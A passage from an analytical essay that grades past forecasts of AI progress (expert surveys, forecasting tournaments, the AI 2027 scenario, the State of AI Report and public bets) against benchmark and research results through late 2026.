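Alexander, who also used the answers to the year question, was more impressed than Levermore. He wrote that the experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, and he found it "mind-boggling" that they had picked 2023 for the history essay. His own table has AI doing six tasks sooner than forecast, two on time and eight late, three of those eight by a year or less. The 2023 forecast was exactly right, but it came only from respondents who had to name a year. The forecast from both questions combined was 2026, about three years too late.

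### The 2019 survey

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in late 2019 and used forecasts from 296 of them. To make the answers easier to check, they asked when each task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible.

They also compared the number of tasks that researchers expected AI to achieve by 1 January 2022 with the number it did achieve. Based on the 2016 answers, the expected number was 3.92 (95% range 1 to 7), and AI achieved two, Atari and poker. Based on the 2019 answers, it was 1.65 (range 0 to 4), and AI achieved one. Progress was slower than expected both times, but chance could easily explain either gap.

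Zhang and colleagues counted two successes by the start of 2022, and Levermore counted ten just over a year later. Some of the difference reflects progress in AI, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but most of the rest comes from different standards of proof. Zhang and colleagues noted that AI might already be able to write the essay or answer the factual questions, but to their knowledge nobody had tested recent language models on those exact tasks.

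The 2019 respondents saw an even chance that the Atari task would be accomplished by 2024. DeepMind announced Agent57, which accomplished it, five to six months after they answered.

### The tasks in December 2026

More than ten years have passed since the 2016 survey, so many more of its forecasts can now be tested. The table gives each forecast as the number of years from mid-2016 until a 50% chance of the task being done. The lateness ratio uses the forecast that combines both questions, and a ratio given as a minimum means that nobody had publicly done the task by December 2026.

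| Task | Year question | Both questions | What happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 43.4 | Early: 2026, at least for the proofs | 0.2 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 | 33.8 | Early: late 2025 | 0.3 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 8.8 | Early: March 2020, on Zhang and colleagues' reading | 0.4 |
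| Write simple Python code | 10 | 8.2 | Early: 2021 | 0.6 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 9.6 | Early: about the start of 2023 | 0.7 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 10 | 11.8 | Early: April 2026, judging by pace | 0.8 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 3.6 | Slightly early: July 2019 | 0.9 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 10 | 8.4 | Late, not yet done | At least 1.2 |
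| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 | 6 | Late, not yet done | At least 1.7 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | 5.6 | Late, not yet done | At least 1.8 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | 3 | Late, not yet done | At least 3.5 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 30 | 33 | Not yet due | |

**Mathematics.** The Putnam is a yearly contest for undergraduates in North America, with a top mark of 120. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted a 10% chance of such a result within 15 years, and it took less than ten.

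The theorem task asks for AI that "routinely and autonomously" proves publishable results and also thinks up the theorems. AI met the standard for proofs by October 2026 at the latest, with its result on the Unique Games Conjecture. It was also producing results in bulk by then. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) mentions hundreds of AI-generated results that OpenAI released on a single day. It is more doubtful that AI has met the requirement to think up the theorems, because the best-known of these results answer questions people had posed.

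In April 2026 a humanoid robot from Honor, a Chinese phone maker, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. Nobody has staged the exact race in the survey, but a robot win seems clearly feasible.

Several companies have filmed robots folding clothes, but no public test has shown one matching an average shop employee in both speed and quality. Robots can also assemble small brick structures, but the task is to assemble "any" Lego set, and some sets have thousands of pieces. Both tasks need dexterous hands, which makers of humanoid robots still name as their main difficulty, whereas running mostly tests motors and balance.

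Researchers expected Angry Birds to be the first task to fall in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and it is the worst miss in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large laboratory had put effort into it, since university teams with modest computers usually win the yearly contest. In StarCraft, a similar case, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the very best.

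As of December 2026, the Angry Birds miss reflects what laboratories choose to work on more than what they can do. General models now learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people, so a leading laboratory could probably build an Angry Birds champion within a year. The task may already be feasible under the survey's definition, which would still be later than forecast, but by less than the table suggests. Folding laundry is a clearer miss, because companies are spending heavily on it and have not succeeded.

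Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years on the year question, so if the forecasts were well calibrated, about half of those tasks should have been feasible by mid-2026. Seven were, including the six that Levermore counted and the race. Atari is an eighth if Agent57 counts. The Lego task counts as a failure. The remaining six include reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor and writing a song that could pass for a particular artist's. Some of these six are probably feasible, but nobody has tested them on the survey's terms. With Atari included, the total could be anywhere from eight, which would be almost perfect calibration, to fourteen, which would mean that the researchers were much too pessimistic.

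The respondents did worse when they were nearly sure. For nine tasks, the median respondent's date for a 90% chance of success was within ten years, so about eight should have been done by now. When Alexander checked in 2023, only Angry Birds had missed its 90% date. StarCraft and laundry have since missed theirs, bringing the total to at least three of the nine.

### How later surveys moved the dates

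AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023. Researchers often moved their forecasts to later dates. The median forecast for the history essay moved from 2023 in the 2016 survey to 2025 in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey closed.

Alexander calculated that the predicted date for the median task moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If respondents had been estimating a date, it would not have changed unless they learned something new. If they had been answering "about six years" for anything that sounded hard but possible, it would have moved by the full six years. He compares this habit to Platt's Law, the joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. If the 2016 respondents did this, they might have looked accurate partly because six or seven years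 happened to be right for several of the tasks that year.

The 2022 respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They gave AI an even chance of winning at poker by 2027, though a system called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. They may have assumed that the organisers would not ask about a task already achieved, and so taken the question to mean something harder. That wouldn't explain their forecasts of between four and ten years for five tasks that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT achieved soon afterwards.

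Alexander reports that AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none later. He was writing less than a year after the survey, and the earliest expected date was 2024, so no task could yet be late. By December 2026, two tasks could be late, and both were: Angry Birds (expected in 2024) and StarCraft (2025). The size of the early errors does count against the respondents, who had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

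In mathematics, revising the dates did make the forecasts more accurate, though they were still too late. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast moved from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam and from 2066 to 2037 for theorem proving.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, at least for the proofs |
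| Laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Lego | 2026 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |

After ChatGPT's release, researchers predicted earlier dates for AI capabilities. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and were one year earlier on average. The forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after barely changing between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts reports that the forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel moved earlier, to about 2030. Yet 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare still had later dates than in 2016.

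Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in 2019, when the predicted dates for 13 of 18 tasks were earlier than in 2016. They reanalyzed the 2016 answers using their own method of combining forecast curves, which could explain some of the disagreement.

The 2023 survey added seven tasks, including solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Respondents thought it was one of the few tasks that would probably take AI more than ten years. Three years later, in November 2026, one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI.

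More recent expert panels have also underestimated AI progress in software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems, a level the experts had expected to take about five years. The sets change, so later scores could be lower.

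In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the longest programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

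## Forecasting tournaments, graded scenarios and bets

Tournament organisers pay or rank forecasters for accuracy, and people who bet risk their own money, whereas researchers who answer a survey gain nothing by being right. A few authors also publish detailed forecasts and later grade them.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

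Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built, consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests. Computer science students who tried them scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to postgraduate level. Of the other two benchmarks, one tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos, and the other whether it could recognise images altered to fool it.

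The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on videos and somewhat slower on altered images.

Google released the Minerva result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best MATH score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing doesn't explain the error in their longer forecasts. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in June 2025, but scores reached that level three years early, for a lateness ratio of about 0.2. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

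Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made some forecasts too narrow. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, wrote that the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict MATH scores with a tool that had no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

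The forecasters had little evidence to work from. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, MATH's creators had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that real progress would need better algorithms. But few people had yet tried to do well on the test, so the early scores were weak evidence of how hard it was. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

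### The 2023 round

After seeing these errors, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had been slightly too optimistic. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile, so he had been slightly too pessimistic. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU, where their median forecast in July 2022 was around 72.5% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

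Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do worse than professional forecasters, because the experts he had talked to in 2021 and 2022 had been even more surprised than the contest's forecasters. In 2023 the experts did better. He suggests that the experts he talked to earlier had guessed casually in hallway conversations, and that experts think harder when they have to write down a number. The people who volunteer to do so may also know the most.

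By June 2025, the contest's last closing date, the best models were scoring over 90% on MATH. The original forecasters had expected little more than 50%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Participants then tried to persuade one another and could revise their answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

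Four of the AI questions turned out far better for AI than either group expected. One asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, the standard for a gold medal. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

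| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' early MATH forecasts were especially poor. At the start of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thinks they had not heard of the result. Some participants later cited his contest, and one called it "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

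These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts), and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. But assuming no change works very badly for a benchmark on which scores can jump by 40 points in a day.

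Both groups also expected that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 Planned Obsolescence predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

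### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes most of them as early-career people from AI circles. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's abilities than the 2022 superforecasters.

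| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
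| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. However, RE-Bench's final figure is based on five of its seven tasks, and stronger models that were not tested might have scored higher. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%, which made forecasting easier for people who answered late.

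The forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Some of them expected laboratories to avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest a dangerous hacking ability and draw scrutiny, so the forecast was partly about what companies would disclose. They overestimated the SWE-bench score by seven points.

The largest error was in revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. This was partly because the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct starting point was the three companies' combined revenue in December, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

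Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

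The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark, and that her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. The one benchmark she underestimated was FrontierMath, because she answered a week before OpenAI announced o3.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra predicted ten things that AI would or would not be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose an easier task, to which she gave about an 80% chance, and a harder one, to which she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

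| Area | About 80% likely | Verdict | About 20% likely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a complex new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film fit for a festival | Not done |
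| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a story game as good as two acclaimed ones | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 olympiad, whereas every model that reached the gold standard in 2025 had failed the hardest problem.

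Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if exactly one of the film and the birthday party is done by the end of December, she will have been right about four of the five easier tasks and four of the five harder ones. That would match her probabilities and give her a Brier score of 0.16. The scoring is loose, because she is the judge and some tasks have no agreed test. The two AI models she asked to look for evidence disagreed about the birthday party.

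She had also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was clearly too low.

### The expert panel and the Millennium problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose forecasts for programming benchmarks were too low. LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in a round that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

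It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day.

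The Brier penalty for a 60% forecast of an event that happened is only 0.16, which makes the experts look better than they were because their forecast covered 15 years. If they had given the problem the same chance of being solved each year, 60% by 2040 would imply a chance of about 6% in the first year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it to come in 2035.

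### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In it, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company early in 2027, then speeds up research so much that superhuman AI arrives before the end of the year. The story includes many figures that readers can check.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a lateness ratio of about 1.5.

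| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The graders got the 65% figure by averaging within categories, then across them. The average of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. The graders preferred the 65% figure because they consider capabilities a better guide to the overall pace.

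The group's prediction for the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was also unclear. Progress was 104% as fast as in one of its projections, but only 66% as fast as in its published graph, which contained an error.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. When a commenter at Second Thoughts questioned the figure, one of the graders replied that it was low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. When they graded it, they estimated that AI was helping about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start.

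The group graded itself again in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, for a lateness ratio between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of the improvement may be because they no longer graded the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. The worst remaining error was about how many Americans would name AI or technology as a major problem. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the graders saw no sign of that.

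In November the group found a measure on which the story had been too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at almost twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level not reached in the story until about five months later. That would be a lateness ratio of about 0.8. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

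The calculation covers only one company and depends on METR's estimate, which has a wide uncertainty range. But it was the group's second surprise in that direction that year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported that coding agents were improving faster than the group expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

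### Why AI 2027 was too fast and earlier forecasters too slow

Forecasters who expected rapid change did not consistently overestimate AI. On SWE-bench, *AI 2027* predicted 85% for mid-2025, and the AI Digest respondents, who were also optimists, predicted 88% for the end of the year. Both predictions were too high. But the same respondents' predictions were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and respondents who expected machines to outdo people before 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later.

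The starting score seems to matter more. The top score on MATH was 7% in 2021, which left plenty of room for a sudden jump. On SWE-bench Verified it was about 72% when *AI 2027* came out, and Epoch AI found that models had between them solved only 87% of the problems. To meet a forecast of 85% or 88%, a single model therefore had to solve about as many problems as all models combined. Forecasters reasoned that scores usually climb quickly to the top once they start rising, and that laboratories were working hard on this test. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is unsure why the scores fell short.

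Hypermind's forecasters also made their predictions earlier, in 2021, before anyone had seen a language model gain 40 points on a hard test. By 2025, forecasters knew about Minerva, GPT-4 and o3, and people who have just been surprised by fast progress tend to predict more of it.

A third reason applies only to *AI 2027*, whose authors have said that the story ran faster than their median forecasts, although it was close to what most of them considered the single most likely date. Lifland's median for AI that codes better than any human was 2030, while the story put it in March 2027. Grading the story therefore exaggerates how optimistic they were.

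Scenarios also tend to move too fast when the writer picks the most likely outcome at each step. Suppose a plan has three consecutive steps, each with a two-in-three chance of taking six months and a one-in-three chance of taking eighteen. The writer will describe a plan that takes 18 months, but the chance that all three steps go that quickly is only about 30%, and the average total is 30 months. These numbers are invented, but delays in technology are usually lopsided in this way.

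Cautious forecasters start from how often similar things have happened. This keeps them from being swayed by exciting stories, but it also makes them slow to expect unprecedented events, as happened with the olympiad gold medal.

### The State of AI Report

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. The report lists 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half.

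The latest batch did worst by the strict count, with two hits out of ten. If the true hit rate were 50%, a batch of ten would have two or fewer hits about one time in twenty, so the result may be bad luck. The other yearly totals are also too small to show a trend.

The authors point out that comparing their record to coin flips would be unfair, because many of their predictions concerned specific and unlikely events, such as the collapse of a named takeover. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether they were well calibrated. Among the predictions made up to 2024, they did best on what companies would do with AI (75%, counting partial successes as half) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each).

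Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They also marked as a miss their 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model, but it later came true. Other misses named the right trend but the wrong company, much as Ford correctly predicted when driverless taxis would arrive but not who would run them. The authors were also too pessimistic in predicting that investment in humanoid robots would tail off, which it didn't.

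The authors grade their own work, but they publish a reason for each verdict and leave the original wording in place. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades other people's predictions, had a hit rate of 20% in September 2026, with one of five settled forecasts coming true. It picks the loudest public claims, so a lower rate is to be expected. It marks Amodei's forecast about code as a miss, though a lenient scorer could count it as nearly right.

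### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

Bets have been part of AI forecasting since Levy's wager on chess in 1968, and they make people commit to terms. In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that some people in the AI safety community were far too sure that dangerous AI was only a few years away. They offered to bet up to $1,000 against them on seven events:

- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU
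- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad
- a training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breakages, at close to human speed
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

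They bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version running to 2030 at three to one in their favour.

Two people accepted the bet. Less than three months after the offer, Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH. Barnett conceded in March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Later results supported their early concessions. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a standard sample of MATH problems in 2024, and the olympiad gold followed in July 2025. However, the bet referred to a version of the olympiad challenge that required proofs a computer could check, and the 2025 winners wrote theirs in ordinary language, so a strict judge might have required another event from the list.

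The two men were right about the robot and probably about Tesla, judging by the available crash figures. A commenter who worked with robots answered "no" to all seven events for 2026 and to six for 2030, but declined to bet. Like the survey respondents of 2016, these sceptics were too pessimistic about text and mathematics but were right to doubt progress on machines in the physical world.

### Caplan's exam bet

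In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University with a long record of winning public bets, gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. He then bet Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. Nine months earlier, Barnett had bet against fast progress.

In March 2023 GPT-4 took a newer exam of Caplan's and got 73, an A. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that "GPT-4 is the wolf." The bet requires five A grades and gives AI almost six more years from that point to earn them. But Caplan had taken an earlier D as evidence that an A was at least six years away, and the first A came about two months later.

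### The olympiad odds

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of AI, have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will improve. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress and Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a question they would give different odds on, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, but they staked no money.

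| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |

All four did badly, since even Yudkowsky thought the event unlikely. But he had given it at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had considered their views equally plausible should now have favoured his by at least two to one. That is a modest shift, and a single contest can't settle an argument about the whole course of AI. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and in 2025 no system that reached gold solved the hardest problem.

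Christiano used to expect slow progress, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause in development.

### Marcus against Brundage

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had reported GPT-3's failures, made a bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At these odds, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%.

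Five of the tasks are understanding a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without made-up facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two more are writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't a programmer, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The last three are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

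The bet has just over a year to run. AI is already close on several tasks, including games and proof checking. But only seven tasks are outside the prize-level group, so Brundage needs at least one from that group to win. The strongest candidate so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though Marcus could object that Alpöge worked on it with Claude.

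## Whether errors depend on how precisely the barrier was defined

Many forecasts that proved too pessimistic were about exact targets, such as a score on a mathematics benchmark, while many broken promises were about vague ones, such as "complete autonomy". People often generalise from this that precisely defined barriers fall sooner than forecasters expect and vaguely defined ones fall later. If that were true, a reader could correct a forecast from its wording alone.

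### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The most direct evidence comes from 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Their deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away, and forecasters competed for prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Prieto checked whether the forecasters had expected too much progress or too little.

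| Kind of question | Example | Progress compared with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Faster |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the top graphics chip | Slower |
| Publications | Number of new papers in one branch of machine learning | Slower |
| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly slower, possibly by chance |

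For each question, the forecasters had assigned probabilities to a range of possible results, and Prieto found the percentile at which the real result fell. If they had given an 80% chance to a benchmark score below 60 and the score was 60, the result was at the 80th percentile. Over many questions, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the forecasts were unbiased. Percentiles that bunch near 100 mean that AI advanced faster than forecast. Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which lower is better, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text.

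Together, the 69 results did not differ significantly from an even spread, so the forecasters showed no overall bias. But they were too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about computing power and publications, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Prieto's study can't settle the claim about precision, because it compared kinds of quantity and all four kinds of question were precise. Each named a quantity and a date, and anyone could look up the answer. The result does rule out the strongest version of the claim, since equally precise questions produced errors in both directions. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also erred in both directions. They were too pessimistic about AI benchmarks and too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen, which is just as easy to measure.

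Some of the questions were also poor measures of AI progress. One used a list of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines have no graphics chips. The number of papers published in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. The biggest misses on computing power came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. One shortage can make several forecasts wrong at once, so the 69 questions provide less evidence than 69 independent ones would. Most of them also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

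The forecasts were not very accurate. Metaculus uses a log score, which is higher when a forecaster gave more probability to what happened. A flat guess, which treats every result in the range as equally likely, scores zero. These forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. About 70% of these forecasts beat the flat guess, which is less poor than it may sound, because even perfect forecasts sometimes lose to a flat guess. Someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice will beat a flat guess on only two rolls in three, because the flat guess gives more probability to rare totals such as 2 and 12.

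The size of the errors is more worrying. When the forecasters were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. If they had been well calibrated, it would have been four times as likely to fall between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

### Twenty-five predictions compared

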